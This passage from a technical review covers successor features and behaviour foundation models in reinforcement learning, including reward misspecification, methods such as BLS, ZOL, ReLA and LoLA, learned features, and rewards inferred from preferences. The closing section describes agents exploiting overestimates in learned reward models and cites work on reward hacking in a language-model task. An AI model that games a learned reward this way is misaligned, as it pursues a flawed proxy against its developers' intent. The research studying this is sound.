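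Meta-learning agents can learn to make this trade-off because they train to maximize their total return over a set number of episodes. In MetaBFM, the user can control it by having the agent explore in early episodes and exploit its estimates in later ones. In a 5 × 5 grid with sparse rewards, agents that did this outperformed agents that relied on standard task inference throughout. Grigsby and colleagues note that choosing these settings may require trial tasks or a rule that adjusts them while the agent acts.

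## What happens when the reward is not linear in the features?

If no weight vector can express the reward, the fitted weights converge to an approximation that more experience does not improve. The agent may still behave well, because it can choose the right policy without knowing the exact reward, but it can also choose badly even after seeing the reward of every state.

### Two kinds of error

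Suppose the four kinds of object in the colour-and-shape rooms have the rewards below. The agent meets all four equally often and fits one weight for each colour and one for each shape.

| Object | True reward | Best linear prediction | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange box | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Orange triangle | −0.7 | 0 | −0.7 |
| Blue box | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.7 |
| Blue triangle | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |

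An agent that acted on these predictions would collect both kinds of box, earning 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 for one of each, and would have no reason to collect triangles. Collecting orange boxes and blue triangles instead would earn it 1.6.

Let w* be the weights with the smallest mean squared error over everything the agent meets. If the rewards have no noise, the error of any estimate ŵ splits into two parts:

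r − φᵀŵ = (r − φᵀw*) + φᵀ(w* − ŵ)

The first part is misspecification and the second is estimation error. Their mean squares add up to the total mean squared error because the error left at w* is uncorrelated with every feature. In the example, misspecification contributes 0.7² = 0.49 however many objects the agent collects. Estimation error contributes about 0.49 × 3/n after n objects, since the colours and shapes leave three independent quantities to fit. This is about 0.049 after 30 objects and 0.0005 after 3,000.

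Misspecification also slows estimation, because in a small sample the part of the reward that a linear fit cannot capture acts like noise. In ridge regression, the uncertainty estimate does not reflect this problem. It depends on a matrix V built only from features, so it shrinks at the usual rate even when the fit is poor. OpTI-BFM uses this uncertainty to guide exploration, so it can end up with low uncertainty about a wrong reward estimate.

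Giving the agent the full reward function removes only the estimation error if the agent must still approximate the reward as a linear function of the features, with weights w. This is why SF, Reinke and Alameda-Pineda's successor-feature agent, could perform worse than ordinary Q-learning in the driving task even though its weights were fitted in advance.

### How much a non-linear reward can cost

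In 2018, Barreto and colleagues extended their guarantee for generalized policy improvement (GPI) to rewards that no weights can express:

‖Q* − Q_π‖ ≤ 2(‖r − rᵢ‖ + minⱼ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖ + ε)/(1 − γ)

The double bars stand for the largest difference over all states and actions. The true reward is r, the linear reward the agent uses in its place is rᵢ, and each rⱼ is the reward of a task whose best policy the agent has stored. The last term, ε, is the error in the stored policies' estimated values. If the true reward is linear, the first term is zero.

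For the four objects above, the first term is 0.7. With γ = 0.95, it adds 28 to the bound, compared with a maximum possible loss of 40. The bound grows in proportion to the distance from the nearest linear reward, but like the earlier bounds, it describes only the worst case.

Barreto and colleagues also tried deliberately inadequate features. Their agent moved around a simulated 3D room, saw only camera images and collected four types of object. Its features were the rewards of its training tasks. In one version, every training task gave the third and fourth types the same reward, so no weighting of the features could give them different rewards. This sometimes hindered transfer to new tasks where the two types had different rewards, but it generally had little effect. The test doesn't isolate the effect of the features, because changing the training tasks also changed the stored policies.

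Reinke and Alameda-Pineda varied how non-linear the rewards were. They drew random rewards for the four kinds of object, fitted a linear model to each set and recorded its mean absolute error. They then sorted the reward functions into seven levels by this error, from 0–0.25 up to 1.5–1.75, and trained SF and SFR on 300 tasks at each level. At the lowest level, SF earned about as much reward as SFR. SF's reward relative to SFR's fell as the error grew, and at the highest level SF earned less than half as much.

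Neither agent had to estimate the reward while acting, so the growing gap is good evidence that misspecification hurts performance. The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because rewards can clash strongly with a linear model only if they are far from zero, so the harder levels also offered more reward to an agent that could tell the objects apart. The error scale is also puzzling. With rewards between −1 and 1, the best linear fit cannot leave a mean error above 1 per kind of object, yet the paper describes figures such as 1.625 as means. They would make sense as totals over the four kinds, in which case 1.625 is about 0.4 each. The figures are safest to use as a ranking of difficulty.

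### Why least squares can choose the wrong policy

Least squares fits ordinary states more closely because there are so many of them. Suppose a corridor has 100 states, all with known rewards. The features are a constant and a position, which is −1 at the left end, 0 in the middle and 1 at the right end. The table compares the least-squares fit with the fit that minimizes the largest single error.

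| Place | Number of states | True reward | Least squares | Smallest largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left end | 2 | 1 | −0.01 | 0.7 |
| Middle | 58 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.3 |
| Right end | 40 | 0.2 | 0.15 | −0.1 |
| Total squared error | | | 2.4 | 9.0 |

Least squares ranks the two best states last. With that fit, an agent that can reach either end and stay there would go right and earn 0.2 per step instead of 1. The other fit has almost four times the squared error but sends the agent left. It also has the better guarantee under the 2018 bound, because its largest error is 0.3, compared with 1.01 for least squares. However, a single wrong label could change this fit completely.

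Adding more labels in the same proportions would not change the least-squares weights, but changing the proportions can reverse the agent's choice. If the left end had four states instead of two, the least-squares fit would slope the other way and the agent would go left. The way the data is collected can therefore determine which policy the agent follows, even when every label is correct.

### Fitting the ranking as well as the rewards

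Tu and colleagues designed BLS, published in October 2026, to correct this bias. It rests on their bound, given earlier, on the loss from following the best policy for a reconstructed reward r̂. To derive the bound, let m(s) be the discounted number of visits to state s by the best policy for the true reward r, and m̂(s) the number by the best policy for r̂. Then:

Loss = Σ(m − m̂)r = Σ(m − m̂)r̂ + Σ(m̂ − m)(r̂ − r)

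The first sum on the right cannot be positive, because no policy earns more than the second policy under r̂. The loss is therefore at most the second sum, which is at most the total difference in visits times the largest reward error. In the corridor with γ = 0.95, an agent that starts at one end or the other makes 20 discounted visits there. The two sums are −3.2 and 19.2, so the true loss is 16, while the final bound is 40.4.

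Least squares minimizes the reward error but does not account for the difference in state visits. BLS cannot measure that difference without already knowing the best policy. It relies instead on the conjecture that the agent will visit roughly the right states if the reconstructed reward keeps the best states above the rest. Tu and colleagues describe this as an empirical observation, not a guarantee.

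The method divides the labelled states into a high-reward set G and a set N containing all the others. It then adjusts the task vector z to reduce a soft-margin loss:

L(z) = log Σ_G exp(−φᵀz) + log Σ_N exp(φᵀz)

The first term depends mostly on the lowest predictions in G and the second on the highest predictions in N, so reducing the loss pushes the two sets of predictions apart. BLS also adds a trust-region term to L(z), which is a constant λ times the mean squared difference between the new predictions and those of least squares.

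In the corridor, switching from least squares to the other fit lowers the soft-margin loss by 0.66 and raises the trust-region term from 0 to 0.066. The switch therefore reduces the combined loss for any λ below about 10, ignoring BLS's rescaling of the predictions. BLS runs 500 gradient steps in less than 1.5 seconds on one graphics card and leaves the pretrained policies unchanged.

### How well BLS works

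Tu and colleagues first tested BLS with five methods of learning features, on nine groups of navigation and manipulation tasks that give a reward only for success. The table shows success rates in per cent for least squares and then BLS, averaged over three random seeds. The two mazes use a simulated four-legged robot.

| Features | Maze antmaze-mn | Maze antmaze-ls | Average of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
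| Laplacian | 48.1 → 67.3 | 15.2 → 15.3 | 13.0 → 18.0 |
| ICVF | 66.3 → 69.2 | 5.5 → 4.0 | 25.8 → 28.3 |
| HILP | 74.3 → 87.7 | 11.9 → 13.5 | 31.1 → 39.1 |
| Forward-backward | 77.5 → 88.8 | 51.5 → 45.7 | 40.8 → 44.8 |
| TD-JEPA | 63.1 → 83.2 | 39.2 → 45.1 | 32.6 → 45.3 |

BLS raised every average but lowered the success rate in 8 of the 45 combinations of features and task group. Some of these drops are within the variation between seeds. A small λ worked better for sparse rewards, while a λ that stays close to least squares worked better for dense rewards, which the agent receives at most steps.

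The earlier figure of 18 improved tasks out of 20 with dense rewards is based on averages over four kinds of features, which include both large gains and large losses. BLS raised the return from 87 to 710 with one kind of features in a task where a point mass has to reach a corner, but lowered it from 192 to 74 with a different kind in another corner task.

Weighted regression, a simpler method than BLS, gives each labelled state a weight of e^(10r), so a state with reward 1 counts about 22,000 times as much as a state with reward 0. On 45 tasks for a simulated humanoid, across five pretrained models, least squares reached 0.496 of expert performance, weighted regression 0.613 and BLS 0.648. Starting BLS from the weighted solution gave 0.700. Most of the improvement over least squares on these tasks therefore came from giving high-reward states more weight, which does not require the soft-margin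 loss.

Adding features did not solve the problem either. With HILP features on antmaze-mn, the success rate of least squares fell from 74.3 per cent with 50 features to 9.2 per cent with 500. BLS reached 79.6 per cent with the same 500 features, so the pretrained model contained a good policy that least squares failed to find. The number of labels stayed fixed as the features increased, so estimation error may have contributed to the drop.

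Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026) describe another way to correct the task vector offline in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*. Their method, ZOL, estimates how much more often a candidate policy would visit each labelled state than the dataset does. It weights the true rewards by these ratios and searches for the task vector that gives the highest weighted total, penalising extreme ratios and large moves from the initial vector.

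ZOL uses true rewards but still depends partly on the features. Its ratios are linear in the features until it makes them positive and rescales them. Without those adjustments, the weighted total would depend on the reward only through the average of feature times reward, so any part of the reward uncorrelated with the features would have no effect. In Tu and colleagues' tests with forward-backward features, ZOL averaged 40.2 per cent, about the same as least squares. It did much better than least squares on one manipulation task, with 33.5 per cent against 7.6, and much worse on some mazes.

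### Changing the forecast

BLS and ZOL look for a better vector among those the agent can already represent. SFR removes this restriction by forecasting complete feature vectors. Reinke and Alameda-Pineda show that, when there are finitely many possible feature vectors, this is the same as giving each one its own one-hot feature. Any reward that depends only on the original features is then linear in the new ones. In the colour-and-shape rooms, the agent would make six forecasts instead of five.

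The number of forecasts can grow quickly. For the three distances in the driving task, each divided into 11 bins, SFR needs 33 forecasts if the reward is a sum of one term per distance, but 11³ = 1,331 if the reward depends on the distances jointly. An agent that has to learn the reward must estimate many more values from the same experience in the joint case, so misspecification falls but estimation error rises. SFR also cannot help if the features omit something that affects the reward, such as object size.

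Tang and colleagues avoid reward weights altogether. For a fixed policy, their network predicts the value of a state and action x directly from the rewards at a set of reference points ξⱼ:

Q(x) = Σⱼ c(ξⱼ, x)r(ξⱼ)/(1 − γ)

The coefficient c(ξⱼ, x) estimates the share of future time the policy will spend near each reference point. Successor features with least squares are a special case in which the features fix the form of these coefficients. The network chooses actions by taking the maximum over several such sums.

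In three simulated control environments, the networks predicted a policy's value under unfamiliar rewards more reliably than successor features did. There is less evidence that they help choose good policies. Tang and colleagues tested that on only one reward per environment, because their data came mainly from a policy trained for that reward. Their method also needs example reward functions during training, so someone has to anticipate what future tasks will be like.

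### Correcting the value while acting

An agent that can act in the new task can measure what its linear reward leaves out. Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, introduced two ways of doing this. The first, ReLA, uses the fact that values add up when rewards do. If z is the task vector of the current policy and ŵ is the least-squares estimate, then:

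Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a, z)ᵀŵ + Q_left(s, a)

Q_left is the same policy's value under the leftover reward, r − φᵀŵ. ReLA trains a small network to predict Q_left from the rewards the agent receives, then adjusts z to increase the total. In the corridor, staying at the left end has a value of −0.2 under the least-squares reward and 20.2 under the leftover reward, for a true value of 20. But an agent that starts with the least-squares policy goes right, and it learns about the large leftover reward on the left only if it explores there.

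The second method, LoLA, searches for a better task vector instead of learning a correction. It draws several task vectors around its current one, runs each policy for a fixed number of steps from the same state and adds up the true rewards. It then moves towards the vectors that did better than the others. It uses the linear forecast only for the value after the last step. With γ = 0.98, that forecast gets 13 per cent of its full weight in runs of 100 steps and 0.6 per cent in runs of 250, so errors in the linear reward have little influence. However, LoLA has to reset the environment to states it has visited before, which is easy in a simulator but rarely possible elsewhere.

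Sikchi and colleagues tested LoLA and ReLA on 64 tasks with four kinds of behaviour foundation model. Both methods improved on the initial policies by 10 to 40 per cent within a few tens of episodes. LoLA improved steadily, while ReLA often got worse before improving, especially in point-mass mazes.

Sikchi and colleagues also tested whether compressing the reward caused the poor initial policies. Starting from a random task vector, they searched the same pretrained policies for 3 million steps, once with the true reward and once with its linear reconstruction. The true reward consistently led to better policies. With the reconstructed reward, searching with a fixed dataset still gave some improvement, so the pretrained policies were not fully optimal even for their own linear rewards. Searching online with the reconstructed reward sometimes led to worse performance than the initial policy's.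 They suspect that the linear predictions were less accurate there because the agent reached states unlike those in the training data.

### What each method needs to know about the reward

| Method | Information about the reward | Acts in the new task first? |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | Labels for a sample of states | No |
| BLS | The same labels and a threshold for high rewards | No |
| ZOL | The same labels | No |
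| SFR | The reward for every possible feature vector | Only if it must learn the reward |
| Tang and colleagues' network | Rewards at the reference points, and example reward functions for training | No |
| ReLA | Labels for a starting vector, then rewards met while acting | Yes |
| LoLA | The same as ReLA, with resets to earlier states | Yes |

These differences make the methods hard to compare. On the nine groups of sparse-reward tasks, Tu and colleagues gave ReLA and LoLA 20 episodes per task. Averaged over the five kinds of features, ReLA succeeded 20.8 per cent of the time and LoLA 27.7 per cent, compared with 28.7 per cent for least squares and 35.1 per cent for BLS. An episode that never reaches the goal does not reveal where the goal is, whereas BLS starts with a labelled sample and uses the states with the highest reward as its set G. BLS's higher success rate therefore reflects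 both the method and the labels it was given.

When the goal is known, using it directly can work better than estimating the task vector from reward labels. For 50 target poses of the simulated humanoid, Tu and colleagues used the learned features of each target pose as the task vector instead of fitting one by regression. The success rate was 50.0 per cent, compared with 14.4 per cent for least squares, and refining the vector with BLS raised it only to 51.6 per cent.

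## What changes when the features must be learned too?

An agent that learns its features φ as well as its reward weights w has two extra problems. The features may leave out something that affects the reward. They may also change after the agent has stored its successor features ψ, which then predict features the agent no longer uses. Experimental results differ on how much performance an agent loses by learning its features. Most current systems avoid the second problem by fixing the features before training any policies.

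### Learning features from the first 20 tasks

In the four-room experiment of 2017, Barreto and colleagues let an ordinary Q-learning agent work through the first 20 tasks and kept its data. They then trained a small network to predict the rewards of all 20 tasks at once:

predicted reward in task t = sigmoid(Hᵀx)ᵀwₜ

The input x contains 226 numbers that describe the states before and after a step, including the agent's position and the objects it has already collected. All tasks share the matrix H, which turns x into h features, and the sigmoid function keeps each feature between 0 and 1. Each task has its own weight vector wₜ. Gradient descent adjusts H and the 20 weight vectors together to reduce the squared error. With four features, the network has 904 shared weights and 80 task weights.

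The 20 tasks have independent random rewards for three classes of object, so the network can fit all the rewards only if its features distinguish the classes and the goal. Features that mix the classes work just as well as one feature per class, provided a weighted sum of the features can recover each class.

Most steps give no reward, so a network that always predicted zero would have a small error. Barreto and colleagues therefore discarded 75 per cent of the zero-reward samples. If 2 per cent of steps carried a reward, this would raise their share of the data to about 7.5 per cent.

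The agent with learned features received no reward during those 20 tasks (8 per cent of the 250), which took 400,000 steps. It then learned ψ and w in the same way as the agent with exact features.

### Learned features against exact ones

Agents with learned features and agents with exact features both earned more than twice the average return of the method that reused old policies without successor features. The agents with learned features seemed to reach good performance sooner, even though their features could only approximate the rewards that the exact features expressed perfectly.

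Barreto and colleagues suggest that the learned features gave a denser training signal, though no experiment tested this explanation. The exact features are nonzero only when the agent picks up an object or reaches the goal, whereas the learned features are active almost everywhere and so give ψ something to predict at every step.

Dense features can also make value estimates more sensitive to errors in the successor features. Suppose two learned features both equal 0.5 on an empty step, and picking up an orange object raises the first to 0.9. Weights of 1.25 and −1.25 then predict a reward of 0 for an empty step and 0.5 for an orange object. With γ = 0.95 and an episode that never ends, a policy that collects a discounted total of 2 orange objects has successor features of 10.8 and 10, and a value of 1. A 5 per cent error in the first successor feature shifts that value by 0.675 unless a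 similar error in the second cancels it. With the exact feature, the same percentage error would shift the value by only 0.05.

When Reinke and Alameda-Pineda ran their replication in the same rooms, agents with learned features ranked last among the successor-feature agents. The researchers suggest that different training settings could explain why their result differs from the 2017 paper's, because that paper does not report the settings for its feature network. They trained their own network on a million batches of 128 transitions, with a learning rate of 0.003. The 2017 remark is also about how quickly agents improved, while the replication ranked their overall performance.

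Training settings may not be the whole explanation. In the colour-and-shape rooms, the same procedure with four learned features did slightly better than SFR-R, which had exact features but learned the reward. The procedure did worse with eight learned features than with four.

### Noisy and irrelevant features

Learned features will rarely be exact, so Barreto and colleagues also tested deliberately damaged ones. In addition to the worthless objects described earlier, they added zero-mean random noise to every feature at every step. Both changes reduced the agent's return, but performance fell gradually as the noise increased. The combined loss was roughly the sum of the two separate losses.

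A short calculation suggests why the decline was gradual. Noise with a mean of zero leaves the forecasts in ψ correct on average, though it slows their learning. It does bias the weights. If a one-hot feature is active on a share p of steps and the noise has variance σ², the least-squares weight settles at

ŵ = w · p/(p + σ²)

More data does not remove this bias. With σ = 0.1, the estimated weight is 80 per cent of the true weight for a feature active on 4 per cent of steps, and half the true weight for one active on 1 per cent. In the earlier rooms example, suppose orange and blue objects each occur on 4 per cent of steps and the goal on 1 per cent. The true weights (0.5, 0.4, 1) are then estimated as (0.4, 0.32, 0.5). The estimated values of policies A and B fall from 1.80 and 1.62 to 1.26 and 1.09, so the agent still chooses A.

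The test did not cover features that are missing altogether. If a feature network does not distinguish orange objects from blue ones, averaging will not restore the difference.

### When the features change, stored forecasts stop matching

An agent could keep improving its features as it meets new tasks. But w has to match the current features, while each stored ψ is a forecast of the features the agent had when it learned that ψ. The table shows the errors this mismatch can cause in the rooms example. In every row, the new features and weights predict the reward perfectly, but the agent multiplies the new weights by its old forecasts.

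| Change in the features | New weights | Value of A with old ψ | Value of B with old ψ | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.5, 0.4, 1) | 1.80 | 1.62 | A |
| Orange and blue swap places | (0.4, 0.5, 1) | 1.65 | 1.76 | B |
| The orange feature doubles | (0.25, 0.4, 1) | 1.30 | 1.52 | B |
| The goal feature doubles | (0.5, 0.4, 0.5) | 1.50 | 1.27 | A |

Since the reward predictions are all correct, the agent could not detect the problem from its reward-prediction error. Changes like these can easily occur while a feature network is training, because rescaling a feature and adjusting its weight to compensate leaves the reward predictions the same.

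The agent can still recover each old policy from its stored, matching ψ and w. It can then learn to forecast the new features under that policy, either by following it or by using data collected by another policy. Barreto and colleagues warn that an agent must weigh the benefit of better features against the work of constantly updating its forecasts.

Reinke and Alameda-Pineda's own agent avoided this work by keeping the features it learned from the first 20 tasks. But they point out that fixed features may represent later tasks poorly if those tasks have new kinds of non-linear reward.

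### Using old rewards as features

In 2018, Barreto and colleagues replaced the hidden features with the rewards of a chosen set of base tasks. Suppose that d unknown features φ determine the rewards of D base tasks, and stack those rewards into a vector r = Wφ, where each row of W holds one task's weights. If d of the tasks are linearly independent, the equation can be solved for φ:

φ = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀr

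Every feature is therefore a weighted sum of base-task rewards, and so is every reward that the features can express. For example, suppose the first base task gives a reward of 1 for orange or blue objects, and the second gives 1 for orange and −1 for blue. If a new task gives 0.5 for orange and 0.4 for blue, its reward is 0.45 times the first reward plus 0.05 times the second.

The successor features become ordinary action values, one for each base task. If a policy collects a discounted total of 2 orange objects and 0.5 blue ones, it earns 2.5 on the first base task and 1.5 on the second. Its value on the new task is 0.45 × 2.5 + 0.05 × 1.5 = 1.2, the same value we get by counting the objects directly.

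The agent may still have to learn to predict the base rewards, but those rewards don't change during training, so each feature keeps the same meaning. Barreto and colleagues argue that this makes the method more stable with deep networks. But the number of features must equal the number of base tasks, so each added base task requires another forecast. Someone also has to choose base tasks that cover the differences that will matter in later tasks.

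### Training all the parts together

Zhang and colleagues let the features change and kept a way to translate them. Their robot's network learns φ from camera or depth images, along with w, ψ and a decoder that reconstructs the image from φ. Training alternates between improving the forecasts and jointly improving the reward predictions and reconstructions. Without the decoder, a network trained on one maze could learn to recognise the goal and discard everything else, leaving little to reuse when the goal moved.

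For each new task, the robot starts from the previous task's network and keeps training it. It also learns a matrix Bᵢ for each earlier task i, which converts the new features back into the old ones:

φᵢ ≈ Bᵢφ

If the orange feature doubles, for instance, the matrix halves it. The same matrix converts a forecast of the new features into a forecast of the old ones, so the robot can still use the old weights. The robot first has to estimate how the new features will accumulate under each old policy, so it must keep those policies.

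This approach can also handle changes in the maze, which a fixed ψ cannot. Zhang and colleagues found that it substantially reduced learning time after the first task, in simulation and on a real robot. The translation works only as far as a linear map can recover the old features from the new ones, so it cannot restore information that an earlier task needed if the network no longer represents it.

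### Fixed features do not make forecasts universal

ψ depends on the policy even if φ never changes. Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017), in *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when an agent carries one ψ from task to task without a library of policies. Their agent navigated a 10 × 10 grid to reach a goal with a reward of 1. Each state-action pair had its own feature, so the features could represent any reward exactly.

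When the start and goal moved by one cell every 400 episodes, keeping the old ψ helped a lot. The successor-feature agent also lost less performance after each move than fitted Q-iteration, which learns action values directly. However, it was slower on its first task because it needed a reward model before it could estimate values well.

The researchers then moved the goal through all four corners, which changed the best policy much more. They made the agent explore almost at random after each move, then gradually reduced the randomness. The successor-feature agent took an average of 34.5 steps per episode, compared with 99.5 for fitted Q-iteration.

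With a constant 30 per cent chance of a random action, the successor-feature agent learned the first task but failed when the goal moved to another corner. It succeeded again only when the goal was similar to the first. Lehnert and colleagues attribute the failure to an old ψ that the agent could not adapt to the new policy. But the failing agent had at most 200 steps per episode, compared with 4,000 in the successful test, so it had far less time to find the new goal. The two tests therefore don't show how much of the failure came from ψ rather than too little exploration.

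Lehnert and colleagues conclude that when the best policy changes, a learned ψ can give the agent only a starting point. A library of policies, each with its own ψ, reduces this problem, and universal successor features reduce it further by representing a different policy for each task vector.

### Learning features without rewards

Behaviour foundation models commonly use universal successor features. They usually learn φ from recorded behaviour, freeze it and then train the policies, so the successor-feature predictions always match the features. Forward-backward models learn the features and the predictions together. Di Ventura and colleagues describe training on sampled task vectors z as "pseudo-reward-free", because the made-up rewards φᵀz carry no information about future tasks.

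*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* reports that these models had the best results to date in reinforcement learning without further training on the new task. They can handle both goals and rewards that arrive at every step. Methods trained only to reach goals are less reliable when no single goal state can describe the reward.

Learning features without rewards removes the need for 20 training tasks, but leaves the agent without evidence about which differences between states matter. A common approach is to learn features from which a network can predict the next state's features. If every state has the same features, the prediction is always perfect, but the agent can express only a constant reward. Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models*, found that this training tends to make the features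 of different states more alike, which reduces the range of rewards they can express. They added a term that pushes the features towards being orthogonal, or unrelated to one another. With this term, the simple method matched or outperformed more complex ways of learning features.

More varied features still cannot express every reward. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) describes the quality of the learned features as a critical bottleneck for this reason. The rewards that a model misses depend on how it learned its features. HILP, for example, learns features whose distances reflect how long it takes to travel between states. In the form that Di Ventura and colleagues describe, its reward for moving from s to s′ is

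(φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz

These rewards sum to zero, before discounting, along any route that returns to its starting point, and standing still earns nothing. No z can therefore reproduce a reward for running laps or for staying at a target, although the model might still retrieve a policy that travels to the target.

Adding features widens the range of rewards but can make the policies harder to train. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* traces this to the usual practice of sampling task vectors evenly from all directions. Let λ₁, …, λ_d be the variances of the policies' discounted feature totals along d perpendicular directions. For a random task vector of length 1, the average variance in return between policies is

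(λ₁ + … + λ_d)/d

If the variances add up to 10, the average variance is 0.2 with 50 features but 0.01 with 1,000. At 0.01, most made-up tasks give nearly the same return to every policy, and training noise can hide which policy is better.

The same paper's remedy is to take task vectors from recorded behaviour. The system adds up the discounted features along a stretch of data, scales the result to length 1 and uses it as a task vector. It fits a probability distribution to many such vectors and samples its training tasks from that distribution. This improved performance on new tasks by an average of 20 per cent across seven ways of learning features and three simulated bodies. With 750 or 1,000 features, the usual method nearly failed on two of the bodies, while the new one remained fairly stable.

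The new sampling method also narrowed the gaps between the seven kinds of features. Some features had therefore looked poor partly because of how the policies were trained. However, the method may neglect behaviour that is possible but rare in the data.

Pretraining is also specific to the environments it covers. In grid experiments by Grigsby and colleagues, behaviour foundation models failed to adapt when both the environment and the reward varied.

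## What do these results say about the reliability of learned objectives?

In almost all the experiments so far, agents learned their reward weights from the true reward, which they received either at every step or as a sample of labels. When nobody can write down a reward function, an agent has to infer one from people's preferences or demonstrations, without ever observing the true reward. That problem is harder, so failures in the successor-feature experiments are likely to occur there too, but the successes may depend on observing the reward.

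### Observed and inferred rewards

Preference-based methods usually show a person two short segments of behaviour and ask which is better. The standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that the person chooses segment 1 with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−D))

where D is the total reward of segment 1 minus that of segment 2.

In the rooms example, the true weights are 0.5 for orange objects, 0.4 for blue ones and 1 for the goal. Segment 1 contains three orange objects, one blue object and the goal, for a total of 2.9. Segment 2 contains one orange object, two blue ones and the goal, for a total of 2.3. D is 0.6, so the person chooses segment 1 about 65 per cent of the time.

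An agent that observes noise-free rewards can learn the orange weight from one pickup, whereas an agent that learns from this comparison needs about 440 answers to estimate D with a standard error of 0.1, and D gives only twice the orange weight minus the blue weight. The goal appears in both segments and cancels out, so the agent cannot learn its weight from any number of answers. Adding the same amount to every step's reward would not change the answers either. If the task ends at the goal, an agent that gets this constant wrong may delay finishing.

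*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) bounds the return that a behaviour foundation model loses by inferring its task vector from comparisons between segments. The bound is tighter with more comparisons, but looser if the compared segments hardly differ in some direction of feature space. This is the same identifiability problem as in the colour-and-shape example, except that it involves differences between segments instead of single steps.

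An agent that infers its reward also corrects fewer of its mistakes by acting. When an agent observes true rewards, it tends to correct its overestimates because acting on them brings less reward than it expected. An agent trained on an inferred reward receives exactly what its reward model predicts, so acting doesn't reveal the model's errors, and only new preferences or demonstrations can expose them.

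Filos, Lyle and colleagues (2021), in *PsiPhi-Learning*, studied both situations with successor features. Their method learns from the behaviour of other agents whose rewards are hidden, assuming they usually choose actions with high values ψᵀw. It fits ψ and w to those choices, then uses the Bellman equation to work back to the features φ. To test the inferred rewards, the researchers trained new agents on them and scaled their scores so that 1 matches training on the true reward. The new agents scored 0.92 in a roundabout driving task, 0.77 in CoinGrid (a grid with coloured coins) and 0.35 in FruitBot (a game played from images).

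In another CoinGrid test, the agent could observe rewards. It started with features and policies learned from demonstrations and from its own training tasks. On four tasks with different rewards for red and green coins, its scores ranged from −0.4 to 1 before it had any new experience. After one episode, it fitted new weights by least squares and reached the maximum score of 1 on every task. This shows how quickly an agent can correct its weights once it sees rewards. The two tests differ in too many ways for the gap between 0.77 and 1 to measure how much inference lowers the score.

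In a closer comparison, Yang and colleagues trained a reward model on preferences, used its predictions to label states, and computed a task vector from those labels. On two tasks for a simulated walker, returns were substantially lower than with a vector computed the same way from true rewards. The predicted rewards were bunched in the middle of the range. Shrinking every reward by the same factor would not have changed the best policy, so the model must also have got their relative sizes wrong.

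They then skipped the separate reward model and searched directly for a task vector z that scores the preferred segments higher. This still learns a linear reward, because z defines a reward of φᵀz for each state. The table compares the resulting returns with those of a similar pretrained model that received true rewards. Each figure is the average of four task scores.

| Simulated body | Task vector from true rewards | Task vector from preferences |
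|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 386 | 424 |
| Walker | 720 | 533 |
| Quadruped | 562 | 663 |
| Point mass | 399 | 69 |

Preferences did better on two bodies and worse on the other two. But the 2,000 comparisons covered up to 800,000 steps, while the other model had 10,000 labelled steps. The results show that preferences can be enough to find a good policy, but not that a preference is as informative as a reward.

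### Low error on familiar states

Suppose one state makes up 1 in 10,000 training steps and a reward model overestimates its reward by 2. This mistake adds only 0.0002 to the average error. But with γ = 0.95, the model overestimates the return from staying in that state by 40, so an agent trained on the model has a strong incentive to go there.

Mistakes of this kind can occur even when the model learns from true rewards. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a model fitted by regression to the true rewards on an expert's transitions in a small grid. Its predictions closely matched the true reward on that kind of transition, but it had learned a different rule that depended only on the state after each move. On other kinds of transition its predictions were wrong, and they would have encouraged an agent to approach an object that destroyed the goal.

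*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether new agents could learn from rewards inferred from preferences. A first agent, the sampler, learned alongside the reward model and supplied the behaviour for comparison. The researchers then froze the reward model and trained new agents on it from scratch. They used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward is nearly linear in its observations and actions. Every reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons, but the samplers trained for different numbers of steps, up to 8 million. For each number of steps, the researchers trained ten reward models and five new agents per model.

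Training the samplers for longer improved their performance but made the new agents perform worse. Comparisons from a well-trained sampler mostly showed good behaviour, while those from a less trained one covered a wider range. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the model learned little from the well-trained sampler's data about the poor behaviour that a new agent starts with. This problem did not show in the sampler's own performance. Longer training did not have this effect in a simple grid.

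Another grid shows how a few bad reward predictions can dominate an agent's results. It has an inner and an outer room, and the samplers mostly stayed in the inner one, so they collected little data from the outer one. With a single reward network, some new agents did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the researchers averaged five networks, every new agent did at least as well as its sampler.

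Averaging may have helped by reducing the largest overestimate. An agent that maximizes reward seeks out that error, so it affects the agent's behavior more than the average error does. If the errors in about 200 outer cells are independent and normally distributed, the largest overestimate is typically about 2.7 standard deviations, and averaging five independent networks reduces it to about 1.2.

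Ensembles have since proved less effective in a harder setting. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) tested an ensemble in a language-model task, where it gave only a limited improvement in true reward over the starting policy.

A learned reward can also look reliable in one environment and fail in another. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) gives the example of a robot that plans curved paths for a user who cares equally about short paths and smooth ones, so the true weights are (0.5, 0.5). The estimates (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4) are equally close to these weights. The first estimate does better on one route, where it loses 0.08 in reward and the second loses 0.52, but worse on another, where it loses 0.17 and the second loses nothing.

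Wilde and Alonso-Mora also compared randomly chosen weights in three robot-planning problems. The average correlation between performance in one environment and performance in another was 0.44 for path planning, 0.48 for driving and 0.80 for serving drinks. They prove that near-perfect weights put no limit on how much reward can be lost, and that good performance in a training environment does not guarantee any particular level of performance in a test environment.

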